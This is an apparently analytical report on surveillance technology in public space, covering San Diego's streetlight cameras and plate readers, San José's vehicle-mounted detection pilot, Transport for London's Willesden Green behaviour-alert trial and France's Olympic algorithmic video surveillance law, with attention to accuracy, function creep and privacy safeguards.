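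Much of the opposition concerned immigration enforcement. The mayor assured residents that San Diego did not share plate data with federal immigration agencies. But according to Tamrat, the police report listed U.S. Customs and Border Protection among the agencies that had received data, for criminal investigations unrelated to immigration. Both statements can be true only if the mayor meant that the city did not share data for immigration enforcement. The day after the vote, council leaders LaCava and Lee (2025) asked the police in *Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia* to look into other suppliers because of concerns about data safety.

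In June 2026 four councilmembers tried to cancel the contract through the budget and fell one vote short, according to Voice of San Diego. Raul Campillo, one of the cut's opponents, said the technology had helped catch killers in his district, according to KPBS's *Some library hours restored in San Diego budget* (2026). In October Stephen Whitburn, who had also supported the contract, changed sides, saying the plate readers were causing too much fear among immigrant families.

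Then, on 12 November, news broke that, during a misconduct investigation, the police department's internal affairs unit had used Flock's system to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly in a relationship. Campillo and Marni von Wilpert withdrew their support. According to NBC 7's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), police replied that they had used plate readers in six such investigations and that their rules allowed it. The separate policy for streetlight video does list "internal personnel investigations" among its permitted uses. If the plate-reader rules were equally broad, this was not function creep in the strict sense, because the council had approved a list of purposes that covered this use, even though the use shocked several of the people who had voted for the list.

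On 16 November the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end the use of plate readers, and 5–2 to withdraw approval for the streetlight cameras. By noon the next day every officer had lost access except two administrators who were winding the system down. The city will remove the cameras by 1 February 2027, according to *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras* (Ludy, 2026). Police keep whatever they had already saved as evidence.

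The ordinance is partly responsible for this outcome. Its board could only advise, and the council overrode it in both 2023 and 2025. The yearly vote mattered more because it gave opponents a fixed date on which the cameras needed a majority again, and the council president was able to move that date up from December. KPBS's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026) calls the result a "stunning turnaround" from five months earlier. The procedure was the same in 2025, when the cameras survived, but the politics had since changed. The council had also ended the first network in 2020 without an ordinance, by withholding money.

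Other Californian cities have made different choices about Flock. Santa Cruz leaders voted 6–1 in January 2026 to end the city's contract but left open the option of a replacement, according to Santa Cruz Local's *Santa Cruz leaders vote to terminate contract with Flock* (2026). Mountain View also pulled out, while San José kept its plate readers under tighter rules, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026).

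### Why the police ended up with the cameras

The first contract did not mention the police, but its terms favoured them. The city owned the raw video and the coded records, while GE Current owned its analysis of those records, including patterns of traffic and pavement use. Planners studying how people used a pavement therefore depended on the company's methods, and developers who found a mistake had to raise it with a firm in Boston. Daniel Obodovski, who runs a local group that applies data to city problems, thought that the contract "gave too much power to GE". Detectives did not need the company's analysis because they could use the city's video, which only they were allowed to see.

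The police also needed much less from the network. A planner comparing two streets needs months of counts from cameras set up and checked in the same way, while a detective needs only a few minutes of video from one camera that happened to point in the right direction. A network can provide that video even if most of its counting doesn't work. The police also had staff who handled video evidence every day, whereas the city didn't hire its first data scientist for the streetlights until early 2020, more than three years after the approval.

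The city also had a financial reason to emphasize police use. It expected its 8,000 LED lights to save about $1.5 million a year. At that rate, the savings would take 20 years to cover $30 million, before any interest. The city hoped to save more on maintenance and by dimming the lights, but by 2020 the sensor network was costing about $1.3 million a year to run. The project was supposed to pay for itself. It now needed another justification, and solved crimes were the only large benefit that officials could show. The first item in the City Attorney's leaflet was about crime.

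None of this required a plan to deceive the public. If the council had asked in 2016 who would be able to use each kind of data, and had barred video storage until it had an answer, police would have had to argue to the council for access. The council didn't hear that argument until 2023, after police had had five years to collect success stories.

### Where the lights stood, and whom they recorded

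The Sustainability Department chose the sites for the first network, and the City Attorney stated that neither the police nor the fire department took part. Most of the sensors were downtown, but the city also used federal anti-poverty money to put hundreds of them in low- to middle-income neighbourhoods, which councilmember Vivian Moreno opposed. The city could present that spending as investment in places that needed it as long as the sensors were for safer crossings and better planning. Once the police were the only people getting much use from them, the anti-poverty money had in effect paid for video surveillance of poorer residents.

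The cameras recorded everyone who walked or drove past, but the city could not readily tell how many people that was because so few of its sensors counted pedestrians. Camera locations don't show whose movements police examined, and the department's published examples don't settle the question. Nine of the 28 numbered cases come from District 3, which includes downtown, but police selected the cases to illustrate their successes in every district. The video search logs that the department had to keep would be better evidence. Comparing searches per camera in each neighbourhood with the number of serious crimes reported there would show whether police looked at some communities more closely than crime alone explains.

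The police controlled the second network's cameras from the start. In its *Smart Streetlights Impact Report* (2024), the department described the cameras as part of its "crime-fighting strategy" and allowed for sites in every council district. Tamrat reports that the department's map showed them densely placed in Districts 4, 8 and 9, and that plate readers were especially controversial in Black and Latino communities that already felt overpoliced. Density alone doesn't prove unfair targeting, since districts differ in crime, traffic and population. But the council members for those three districts, Henry Foster, Vivian Moreno and Sean Elo-Rivera, cast the three votes against the plate readers in December 2025.

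## San José's cameras that look for tents and lived-in vehicles

San José put cameras on city vehicles, rather than on streetlights as San Diego had, and used software to search the footage for objects such as potholes, dumped rubbish and vehicles that people seemed to live in. The city hoped to use the locations of lived-in vehicles to learn where homeless people were without detecting the people themselves. In the first phase, the software was good at finding potholes but very poor at recognising lived-in vehicles, and the city dropped tents from the trial. The project has since concentrated on road hazards, and parking officers still make the city's lists of lived-in vehicles.

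### What the trial tested

The Road Safety Conditions Pilot began in December 2023 in Council District 10, in the south of the city. A white Toyota with half a dozen small cameras drove past parked cars and recreational vehicles (RVs), according to Governing's *San Jose Is Using AI to Detect Homeless Camps. Will It Work?* Four companies, Sensen.AI, CityRover, Blue Dome Technologies and Xloop Digital, then ran the footage through their own software. City staff reviewed test footage and compared what they saw with the software's detections. The table gives the results up to July 2024, from the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

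| What the software looked for | Reported accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Potholes | 97% |
| Trash and debris | 88% |
| RVs | 70% |
| Lived-in vehicles | 12.5% |
| Vehicles parked for more than 72 hours | Unreliable |
| Encampments and graffiti | None (the city dropped both, citing limited capacity and privacy) |

The pothole figure is a "true positive rate", which normally means recall, so it doesn't show how often the software marks a pothole that isn't there. The federal summary doesn't define accuracy for the other classes. If the 12.5% for lived-in vehicles is recall, the software missed seven of every eight. If it is precision, seven of every eight vehicles it marked were not lived in.

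People live in few of the vehicles parked on a street, so false alarms can easily outnumber correct detections, and low precision would be hard to avoid. The same would be true of software that looks for companions on a pavement full of strangers.

The two sources also disagree about what the 70% measures. Governing reports it as the accuracy for lived-in RVs, and gives 10% to 15% for lived-in cars. The federal summary gives 70% for RVs in general. An RV has a distinctive shape, but the shape doesn't show whether someone lives in it. If the federal wording is right, 12.5% is the only published figure for how accurately the software identified vehicles that people lived in.

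The 72-hour test failed because the software lost track of vehicles that had moved slightly. Reading licence plates would show whether a vehicle was the same one, but the city blurs plates to protect privacy. To do this job well, the software would have to recognise the same household's vehicle day after day.

### From a coffee maker to a household

Tami Rule, 56, told reporters that she and her husband had moved into an RV after a fire destroyed their apartment. They kept small potted plants and plastic bins of clothes and shoes outside it. A system like the one San José tried would turn images of a home like theirs into a task for a city department in four steps.

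1. **Detection.** The software marks objects. Xloop Digital's program looked for litter on the road, lines of parked RVs and out-of-place items, such as a coffee maker on a dashboard.
2. **Inference.** The software treats these objects as signs that somebody lives in the vehicle. A family on a road trip may also have a coffee maker on the dashboard, while someone who sleeps in a tidy car and drives off each morning shows no signs at all.
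3. **Mapping.** The system records where the vehicle stands. The city blurs faces, plates and addresses, but for people who live in a vehicle, its location is their address.
4. **Response.** The city passes the location to a department, which might send an outreach worker, a cleaning crew or a parking officer with the power to tow.

The U.S. Department of Transportation notes concerns that the trash detector misidentified encampments. Xloop's program used litter as a sign that someone lived at a site, but the trash detector could mistake the site itself for litter. Depending on which detector flagged them, Rule's bins might prompt an offer of housing or a visit from a crew to throw them away.

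Missing a lived-in vehicle can do harm too. Residents make thousands of calls a year to 311, the city's service line, about vehicles that look abandoned. If the city relied on software to identify which of those vehicles people lived in, it would be more likely to tow the ones the software missed.

### The city's reasons and the advocates' fears

Khaled Tawfik, the city's chief information officer, said those calls prompted the trial. The city wanted to know which vehicles people lived in so it could send outreach teams to them.

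The case for using the cameras to find other hazards is stronger. San José has 1,500 miles of roads, and its staff spend hundreds of hours a month looking for problems on them, according to Arias, of the project partner US Ignite. StateScoop's *AI now powers street hazard detection in San Jose, Calif* reports that the city's 311 system receives about 300,000 requests a year. That system depends on residents reporting problems, whereas cameras on vehicles that already drive almost every street could find potholes in neighbourhoods where few people call 311. Encampments also create problems for the city. When San José closed its largest one some years ago, crews removed more than 600 tons of debris in two weeks.

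Mayor Matt Mahan said the city had no interest in who was living outside, but needed to know where all the lived-in vehicles were "so that we can manage them," which could mean outreach or removal. Early in 2024, at Mahan's urging, the council agreed to develop policies to ban RVs near schools, restrict where oversized vehicles can park and create tow-away zones. Students at one high school had pressed for the ban, saying that homeless people had broken into school buildings and left needles on lunch tables.

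Todd Langton, who runs the advocacy group Agape Silicon Valley, feared that the cameras would "turbo charge" the drive to get RVs off the streets. He pointed out that a tow takes away people's shelter and often their documents and medication, and that the city did not have enough beds for everyone living outside. Rule was less worried about towing than about strangers gawking at footage of her belongings. She said she wouldn't mind if the footage helped somebody understand life in a camper.

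The City of San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* sets out the rules for the pilot. They forbid using the data to identify individuals, investigate immigration status or monitor people doing nothing illegal. The city must delete the data or blur identifying details within a month of collection. The authorised uses include parking violations, abandoned vehicles, potholes, large items on pavements and graffiti, but not tents or lived-in vehicles. The rules also do not mention the outreach that Tawfik gave as the purpose. If the city argued that a lived-in RV is a parking matter, the rules would cover it only as a violation, as Langton feared.

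Tawfik said his department shared nothing with the police during the pilot. The protocol bars police from active monitoring but lets them request stored footage. That kind of access led to function creep with San Diego's streetlights. San José stores footage only for a short period, which limits what police could get.

### What the city has done since

A city spokesperson told Thorpe in September 2025 that the pilot had not yet changed how any department worked (*San José reports 97 percent pothole detection in AI pilot*, 2025). A city news release from that month, *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (City of San José, 2025), still listed lived-in vehicles among the things the system was trained to spot. It reported the results for potholes and trash but not the 12.5%.

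The second phase, with $260,000 from the Toyota Mobility Foundation, put cameras on street sweepers and focused on bike lanes and pavements. The city chose these priorities partly from surveys and public outreach, including cyclists' concerns about blocked lanes. People who live in vehicles are hard to reach through online surveys and webinars.

The results, released in February 2026, showed that the software flagged nearly 70% of issues before residents reported them and found 50% more hazards other than potholes than residents did, according to StateScoop's *San Jose, California, reports success with AI-powered streets pilot projects*. The article mentions potholes, dumped rubbish, vegetation and mattresses, but not tents or lived-in vehicles. The mayor's office now describes the object detection as "deployed" for road safety. A report carried by LexisNexis adds that the city was extending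 the cameras to parking enforcement vehicles. That would give the cameras to the unit that deals with lived-in RVs, whatever the software currently detects.

That unit already finds RVs without the cameras. *Parking and Lived-In Vehicle Enforcement* (Ristow, 2026), a memo from the city's transport director, describes two programmes. In the first, which began in January 2025, officers list large vehicles across the city, set up temporary tow-away zones where many are parked together, and coordinate outreach and street cleaning. The second, which began a year later, investigates lived-in vehicles from those lists under the 72-hour parking rule.

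Officers counted about 960 RVs and trailers that they presumed were occupied in autumn 2024, and about 385 in spring 2026. The two programmes together towed a little over 100, so towing alone doesn't explain the fall. In its first five months the second programme opened nearly 1,400 investigations, and more than 1,300 ended in "voluntary compliance", which presumably means somebody moved the vehicle. About half of the vehicles with known plates were investigated more than once, and 155 of them at least three times. Ristow describes this as encouraging "vehicle circulation" and reports that the vehicles have become more dispersed. A vehicle count doesn't show what happened to the people in the roughly 575 missing vehicles. Some may have found housing, and others may have moved to another city or out of sight.

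The memo says that staff will keep evaluating technology to improve the "identification and tracking" of lived-in vehicles, so the city was still considering the idea in June 2026. It does not mention the camera pilot.

The city has also cleared large encampments. ABC7 News' *San Jose removes over 100K pounds of trash from Columbus Park* reports that the city offered $2,000 for each RV at the park in 2025, and that 72 people signed up. An advocate complained about the rules attached to the money and about hotel rooms without fridges or microwaves. The table separates what the city has done from what people hoped or feared the cameras would lead to.

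| Response | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Finding potholes and debris before residents complain | Reported by the city in February 2026 |
| Offering shelter or buying RVs | Documented at encampment clearances, with no stated link to the cameras |
| Towing lived-in RVs | Documented after officers' own inventories and investigations |
| Sending outreach teams to vehicles the software finds | The city's hope in 2024, with no published case |
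| Towing or clearing because of a camera detection | The advocates' fear, with no published case |

Langton was right that the city would tow more RVs, but it did so using officers and lists. Any benefit or harm from the cameras is still hypothetical.

### What an interview adds

The United States usually measures homelessness with the point-in-time count, in which volunteers and staff tally every homeless person they can find on a single night in January. According to Piedmont Exedra, officials generally regard the result as an undercount because volunteers easily overlook people behind bushes or in parked cars. A camera that passed the same street every two weeks would cover far more nights, but would have the same difficulty finding people in parked cars.

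Many counts also include interviews. In San Diego County's 2026 count, 80% of homeless people said they had become homeless in the county, according to The Coast News. The count also recorded 12% fewer veterans living without shelter and 14% fewer people living in vehicles. An official could use the figures on veterans to judge whether a programme for them was working. An image of a vehicle doesn't show whether its occupant is a veteran or became homeless nearby.

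Counting only objects leaves even the number of people uncertain. San José's 385 RVs and trailers could hold 385 people or twice that. At the Coyote Meadows encampment in April 2026, outreach staff worked from a list of names. Partway through the clearance, Mayor Matt Mahan's office reported that crews had cleared 23 structures and that 48 people, or 44% of those on the list, had moved into housing. The number of structures would have been a poor guide to the number of beds needed.

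A map of RVs can show a sanitation department where to put toilets and bins, and repeated drives could show whether a group of vehicles is growing. Staff who talked with Rule would learn that she and her husband had lost their apartment in a fire, which suggests they might need help with rent more than a clean-up. But people can refuse to answer questions, and staff can interview only those they find.

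Changes in method can distort either kind of count. San Francisco reported 22% fewer unsheltered people in January 2026 than two years earlier, but it had also changed how it counted (SFist, 2026). San José now does its own, more frequent counts using several data sources. In September 2026, officials there reported that the unsheltered population had fallen 32% over 18 months, and credited temporary housing and a new tracking system (Rubin, 2026). If the earlier figure came from a different method, part of that fall may be due to the change in method.

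### What researchers propose

In *Survey of City-Wide Homelessness Detection Through Environmental Sensing*, Gersey, Allegrette and colleagues (2025) review methods that go well beyond San José's. They criticise one-night counts as laborious, infrequent and geographically incomplete, and want sensors to provide continuous, "objective" information to help cities direct aid.

TentNet searches satellite images for tents, with a reported success rate of 73.68%. Getting 14 out of 19 right would give the same figure, so the test may have been small. Satellite images are expensive and can't show what is under a bridge, so Gersey and colleagues suggest using video from moving vehicles or existing surveillance cameras. They list trash, graffiti, damaged roads and poor buildings as clues to where homeless people are. They acknowledge that a tent detector will miss the many people who sleep in makeshift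 shelters, in sleeping bags or on the bare ground.

The survey also suggests that air pollution readings could indicate where homeless people are, since they often stay near busy roads and industrial areas, where the air is dirty. This is a weaker proxy because many housed people live beside the same roads. Air sensors would be more useful for measuring what people in a known encampment are breathing, which the survey also proposes. The survey does not test its suggestion that live pollution maps "may help predict encampment migration patterns." It concludes that the new methods significantly improve on manual ones, but it reports no trial comparing a sensing method with a count based on interviews.

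The survey proposes few ethical limits. It recommends encryption for networks of small sensors, and its conclusion calls for responsible data collection and compliance with privacy law, especially when systems track people's movements, as essential for public trust and adoption. It doesn't address who should be allowed to see an encampment's location, whether police may have it, or whether the people living there should have a say. San José's protocol has gaps too, but it forbids immigration investigations and sets a deadline for blurring or deleting the footage.

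## London's trial of behaviour alerts at Willesden Green station

San José used software to detect vehicles and rubbish, but Transport for London (TfL), the public body that runs the Underground, has used it to detect behaviour. From October 2022 to September 2023, TfL analysed live video from Willesden Green, a station in north-west London. The software alerted staff when someone seemed to have fallen, waited too long or stood too near the platform edge. TfL began the trial as a safety project and blurred every face. In the second half, it stopped blurring the faces of suspected fare evaders so that it could prosecute those who regularly avoided paying.

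### What TfL wanted to detect

Most of the evidence comes from TfL's *Smart Stations*, a set of partly redacted internal papers released under freedom of information law. TfL chose Willesden Green because it was busy but had few staff. Before the pandemic, passengers entered or left about 25,000 times a day. The trial used the station's existing cameras, which were about 20 years old. A computer at the station analysed the video ten times a second, gave each person it detected a temporary label, and sent alerts with still images to supervisors' screens.

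TfL began with 77 possible uses and settled on 11 groups in workshops with station staff. France, by contrast, set the list of events for its Olympic cameras by decree. The totals below include alerts that TfL staff triggered while testing the system.

| Group | What the software looked for | Alerts or detections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fare evasion | People jumping over, crawling under or pushing through a gate, or following someone else through | Over 26,000 |
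| Unauthorised access | People passing the gates at the platform ends or the gates to unused platforms | Over 7,000 |
| Safeguarding | Long waits, standing over the yellow line, leaning over the platform edge | About 4,600 |
| Mobility | Prams (4,276), heavy luggage (226), wheelchairs (59) | 4,561 |
| Crime and anti-social behaviour | Bikes and e-scooters (644), raised arms (66), weapons (6), smoking and vaping (4) | 720 |
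| Stranded passengers | People stuck at the gates or the stairs | 127 |
| Unattended items | Bags left behind, animals without a lead | 76 |
| Injury, track and hazards | People on the floor, people or animals on the track, litter, wet floors | No totals given |

In the eleventh group, crowd movement, the system only counted people entering and leaving. The privacy assessment also mentions crushes and crowds running, but TfL left these off the working list.

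Counting alone can be useful in a station. The journalist James O'Malley, in *Test tube*, describes a 2019 TfL trial at Blackhorse Road, where a camera above the ticket gates compared the queues on each side so that a gate could switch direction. A later analysis estimated that automating all the gates could let up to 30% more passengers through. This estimate is projected from a live trial of under two weeks, but TfL could check it by counting again.

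### Three behaviours as rules

Software can only check where a figure is, how long it has been there and what shape it makes, so it can't detect that someone is in distress or about to become violent. TfL's papers give time limits for several alerts but don't include the code, so this section describes the simplest geometry that fits the papers.

The loitering alerts use a marked zone and a clock:

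time since the figure entered the zone > limit

The limit was 15 minutes in the ticket hall and 10 minutes in an area marked for safeguarding. A similar alert went off when someone sat on a bench for more than 10 minutes. O'Malley explains that a long wait may mean a passenger is confused or needs help. TfL grouped these alerts under safeguarding, and set some of that group's time limits to match behaviour before past suicide attempts. But a passenger waiting for a friend, resting a bad knee or finishing a phone call can also trigger these alerts by staying that long. William Whyte filmed a ledge in New York where people sat for about 12 minutes on average, and he took such lingering as the sign of a good public place.

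The clock also depends on the tracker. If a crowd leaving a train hides a seated woman after eight minutes and the tracker then gives her a new label, the clock restarts, and she could sit there for 15 minutes without an alert.

A person breaks the yellow-line rule by staying between the line and the platform edge for more than 30 seconds. A commuter waiting where the doors will open can break it, as can someone on a packed platform with no room to step back. The strip is narrow, so a small error in locating a person's feet can place that person on the wrong side of the line, especially far from the camera.

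TfL wanted to detect aggression but did not have enough footage to train the software. It chose to detect raised arms instead, because people often raise their arms in violent situations, for instance to surrender. The rule probably depends only on geometry, such as wrists above shoulders, and TfL gives no time limit. People also raise their arms to wave, stretch or put on a rucksack, and someone can threaten or shove another person with both hands low. O'Malley acknowledges the false alarms but considers the substitute good enough. He and TfL both point out that staff who couldn't reach a radio could also raise their arms to call for help.

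That use is more convincing than the original one because staff can agree on what the signal means. The station had no reported workplace violence during the trial, so none of the 66 raised-arm alerts is known to have marked an attack on staff. It had no reported weapons incidents either, so the six weapons alerts presumably came from tests in which a police firearms officer carried a machete and a handgun around the closed station. The trial therefore couldn't show how well either alert would work in a real attack.

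### How many alerts reached staff

The system generated more than 44,000 alerts. According to TfL, about 19,000 went to supervisors in real time, an average of 55 a day, and 25,000 were kept for analysis only. The totals by type don't quite fit this split. Alerts for fare evasion, prams and luggage were all meant for analysis only, but they add up to more than 30,000, which leaves about 14,000 for all other types. TfL may have included the pram and luggage alerts in its 19,000.

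Staff acknowledged over 60% of the alerts and marked only 1% as invalid, the label for misidentifications by the software. That 1% doesn't include every false alert, so the software's precision was below 99%. One per cent of 19,000 is 190, yet the detector for bikes and e-scooters alone produced 644 alerts, so many of them false that TfL turned it off. Supervisors could also choose "valid (no action required)", which covered cases such as an employee walking through a restricted gate. The papers give no recall for any alert, so nobody outside TfL can tell how many falls or long waits the software missed.

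TfL corrected some of the errors by changing a rule and others by giving up on the alert.

| Problem | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Parents and children going through a gate together looked like fare evaders, especially at school travel times | TfL excluded people shorter than the gate from the tailgating rule |
| Train drivers set off the alert at a platform-end gate whenever a train terminated there | TfL stopped monitoring that gate |
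| The software confused permitted bikes with banned ones, and children's scooters with e-scooters | TfL turned both detectors off |
| Litter alerts were accurate, but staff found them annoying | TfL turned them off |
| The software missed many fare evaders | TfL watched hours of recordings and retrained it on the missed cases |
| Some supervisors acknowledged alerts hours or days late | The system began acknowledging alerts itself after an hour |

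The litter detector's alerts could be accurate but still useless, because staff gained little from hearing about every paper cup. The last change in the table improved the reported average response time, although staff did not respond any faster.

Some failures came from the data connection and the lighting rather than from recognising behaviour. The system went offline for days because the SIM card in its router had used up its data allowance. Strong sunlight also caused errors, and shadows across the benches interfered with some alerts.

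### Which alerts helped

The yellow-line alert has the best-documented effect. More than 300 of these alerts, about one in seven, led a supervisor to remind passengers over the loudspeakers to stand back. An announcement is a mild response to a possible false alarm, and it doesn't identify anyone. TfL doesn't report whether fewer people stood over the line afterwards.

Staff also learned of several passengers who had fallen and needed help, and sent colleagues to people who had entered closed areas or the track. The alert for a person on the floor also went off for rough sleepers and people begging at the entrances. TfL describes the response as "care and assistance", but the papers don't record what happened to these people.

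Willesden Green has no step-free access to its platforms, and wheelchair users sometimes arrived without knowing this. An alert let staff meet them and explain the alternatives, such as using Kilburn, the next station south, which is step-free. This is a sensible use, because a wheelchair is easy to recognise and a wheelchair user at that station very probably needs help. TfL doesn't say how many of the 59 alerts came from tests or led staff to help someone.

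TfL also suggested using its mobility data to decide which stations should become step-free. But the count of 59 is a poor guide to how many people would use a lift, because most wheelchair users who know about the stairs will travel from somewhere else.

The benefit to people at risk of suicide is harder to judge. The safeguarding alerts averaged about 13 a day, and staff acknowledged only 36% of them. Almost all must have concerned people in no danger, since suicide attempts at any one station are rare. The alerts could still be useful, because glancing at a picture takes seconds and one timely conversation could save a life. But TfL reports no case in which an alert led staff to someone who was considering suicide.

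Use of the system was voluntary, and 25 supervisors and managers tried it. Some relied on it every shift, while others had no interest or forgot their login details between visits to the station. Staff acknowledged fewer alerts towards the end of the trial.

### From blurred faces to repeat offenders

At first, the software blurred every face in the pictures it saved and deleted the pictures after 14 days, although TfL planned to keep the written records of alerts for four years. TfL used detections of fare evasion only for statistics. It had agreed with the trade unions not to send station staff live alerts about fare evasion, because of concerns about violence.

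The software then reported fare evasion more than 300 times on some days. Two internal groups, TfL's revenue protection group and the trial's steering group, approved a six-month extension with a new main purpose of identifying and stopping persistent evaders. TfL removed the blurring for these cases. It also asked for ways to link incidents involving the same person and to keep pictures of repeat offenders for longer than 14 days.

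The software still did not use facial recognition, so staff had to match pictures to people themselves. A staff member who recognised a regular evader would file a report. A revenue inspector would look for an alert that fitted the report, check the pictures with that colleague, and then search for other alerts showing the same person. If the person passed through at about the same time every weekday, inspectors could wait for them then. TfL was also discussing whether to share pictures with the British Transport Police, who might be able to find an offender's name and address.

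In the privacy assessment for this phase, TfL listed prosecuting fare evasion among its aims, yet answered "None" to the question about which criminal offence data it would process. It reasoned that a prosecution would rest on staff statements rather than the software's alert. This is a safeguard against false alarms, but TfL was still keeping the pictures with the aim of prosecuting fare evasion.

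This was function creep, even though TfL updated its assessment and obtained internal approval first. Staff had more protection than passengers because TfL had promised not to use the system to discipline them or measure their performance. The assessment again lists "None" for how much control people would have over the use of their data.

Station staff filed only a handful of reports before the extension ran out, too few to build a case against anyone. The papers record no prosecution resulting from the unblurred pictures.

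The fare evasion counts also have limits as a measure of evasion. The system issued 3,802 fare evasion alerts in June 2023, or about 127 a day, which is 0.5% of the station's daily entries and exits before the pandemic. TfL estimated evasion across its whole network at 3.5%, according to London TravelWatch's *Transport in London monitor* (2026). That estimate isn't limited to people who force their way through gates, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason not to treat the alerts as a full count. Retraining the detector also caused what TfL calls a "huge increase" in alerts, so a rise from one month to the next could come from better software rather than more evasion.

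### What TfL has done since

TfL told O'Malley that it was considering a second phase and would consult local communities and experts before any wider use. Its later trials have focused on danger at the platform edge. By January 2025, software at Custom House, a Docklands Light Railway station, was checking camera footage for objects on the rails, according to the BBC's *TfL aims to use more AI to improve platform safety*.

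In December 2025, TfL began a trial at three Central line stations, West Ruislip, East Acton and Mile End, to detect people on the track. TfL's *Inquest touching the death of Brian Mitchell* (2026), a letter to a coroner, explains that staff would not act on the alerts until the software was reliable. The trial again uses old analogue cameras, because replacing thousands of them across 272 stations would take much longer. A trial on the Piccadilly line has moved more slowly. In September 2025, TfL planned to test ultrasonic sensors and video analytics there, followed by a live phase if the first tests succeeded. TfL's *Platform Train Interface Trial* (2026) describes a contract with Bosch that covers laboratory work and a shadow trial at one station.

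"Person on track" is a much better rule than "person waiting too long", because hardly anyone has an ordinary reason to be on the track, but it detects the danger only once it has begun. Mitchell had been sitting on a platform at Stratford for a long time before he fell onto the track and a train struck him. TfL accepts that noticing his long wait could have been a chance to prevent his death, and the bench alert was meant to catch waits like this. None of the three new trials in the letter times how long people sit. TfL chose to train staff to notice vulnerable passengers, and planned to remove the Stratford bench because it was far from staff and other passengers.

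Facial recognition, which TfL had ruled out at Willesden Green, came to the Underground in August 2026 as a separate police project. TfL's *British Transport Police trialling live facial recognition at Transport for London stations* (2026) describes a four-month trial in signed areas, looking for people on a police watchlist. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that police had so far spent £320,000 on the railway trial and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

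TfL now relies on plain-clothes officers to tackle fare evasion. Under Operation Vector, TfL and the British Transport Police use data and reports from station staff to decide where to send them (Jaffer, 2026, *Inside TfL's crackdown on North Greenwich station's 'barrier bumpers'*). In the operation's first month, officers stopped 467 people, issued 156 penalty fares and reported 175 people for possible prosecution. Siwan Hayward, who chaired the revenue protection group that backed the Willesden Green extension, told reporters that staff provide a "massive amount of feedback" on when and where to look. TfL had too few of these reports at Willesden Green, although it had thousands of pictures.

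## France's Olympic experiment with algorithmic video surveillance

Transport for London decided for itself what the software at Willesden Green should look for, but in France Parliament had to pass a law first. The law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympic and Paralympic Games set up a trial of algorithmic video surveillance, in which software scans live camera feeds and alerts an operator when a defined event seems to occur. The trial was due to end on 31 March 2025. An official evaluation found that the software worked well for only some of the events on its list, and the senators who reviewed it thought the results were too limited to decide the trial's future. Parliament has since revived and widened the trial and extended it to the end of 2030.

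### A request for counting

After serious security problems at the Champions League football final in Paris on 28 May 2022, a government official's report recommended software that would count people, monitor their movement and detect abnormal situations. A Senate inquiry also called for a legal basis for counting people and detecting crowd movements. The evaluation committee's report on the trial, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (Comité d’évaluation, 2025), traces the law to these proposals.

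Another reason was that France had far more cameras than people to watch them. The national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen video operators. With 50 operators on duty at once, each would have 1,400 cameras to watch.

Nice, Marseille, Saint-Étienne and Valenciennes had already bought analysis software without waiting for a law. But the data protection regulator, the CNIL, took the view in 2022 that only a specific law could authorise police to use it in public space.

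The name of the technology is contested. In 2011 Parliament replaced "video surveillance" with "video protection" in every French law, because the government wanted to stress the cameras' protective role. The committee used the neutral term "algorithmic processing" and avoided "augmented" and "intelligent" cameras, which it considered commentary rather than scientific or legal terms.

### What the law allowed

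Article 10 of the 2023 law covered images from existing security cameras and from drones. The only permitted purpose was to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events whose size or circumstances left them particularly exposed to terrorism or serious harm to people. Operators could use the software in and around the venue and on the public transport that served it.

A decree in August 2023 set out what the software could look for. Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025), in *Rapport d’information*, a review for the Senate's law committee, list eight events:

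- an abandoned object
- a weapon, whether someone is carrying or using it
- a person or vehicle going against the common direction of movement
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd movement
- too high a density of people
- the start of a fire

The list does not include loitering, which the London software timed. The law limited use of the system to the national police and gendarmerie, fire and rescue services, municipal police, and the internal security services of SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP.

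The law banned face recognition and any other biometric identification. Operators could not connect the software to other systems that held personal data, and an alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual. The state chose the software. A prefect, who represents the state in each département, had to authorise every use for a renewable period of up to one month. Operators also had to inform the public, and the CNIL could inspect them.

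More than sixty deputies referred the law to the Constitutional Council, which can review French laws before they take effect, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire, Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023). The Council upheld article 10 because of these limits, on the condition that a prefect must end an authorisation when the reasons for it no longer apply. As written, the law only provided that the prefect "may" do so.

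The ban on face recognition applies only to the live software in this trial. A separate law lets police use software to analyse recorded video in criminal investigations. In December 2024 the CNIL gave the interior ministry and six municipalities formal notice to correct their use of one such program, BriefCam. The CNIL had learned of one investigation in which police used the program's face recognition.

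SNCF and RATP also took part in Prevent, a €13.3 million European project that developed a way to find the owner of an abandoned bag through re-identification by clothing colour and general shape. The eight events in the decree include abandoned bags, but not searches for their owners.

### Four events as rules

The decree names the events but gives no measurements, so somebody had to draw the zones and choose the thresholds for each camera. This is called calibration. The table shows the simplest rule a program could follow for four of the events. The suppliers' rules may be more elaborate.

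| Event | A simple rule | What could mislead the software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too high a density | People detected in a zone, divided by its area, exceed a limit | People standing behind others |
| Wrong-way movement | A track runs against the permitted direction for several metres | Someone going back for a dropped glove |
| Crowd movement | Many tracks speed up, scatter or turn at once | Passengers running for a train |
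| Person on the ground after a fall | An upright figure becomes a low, wide one and stays that way | Someone lying down to sleep |

If the density limit is three people per square metre and the zone covers 20 square metres, the software should raise an alert at 60 people. In a packed crowd it may detect only three in four people, in which case it won't raise an alert until 80 people are there, or four per square metre. An engineer who knows this can lower the limit to 45 detections. The error is also easy to find, because two people counting heads in the same image will get roughly the same answer.

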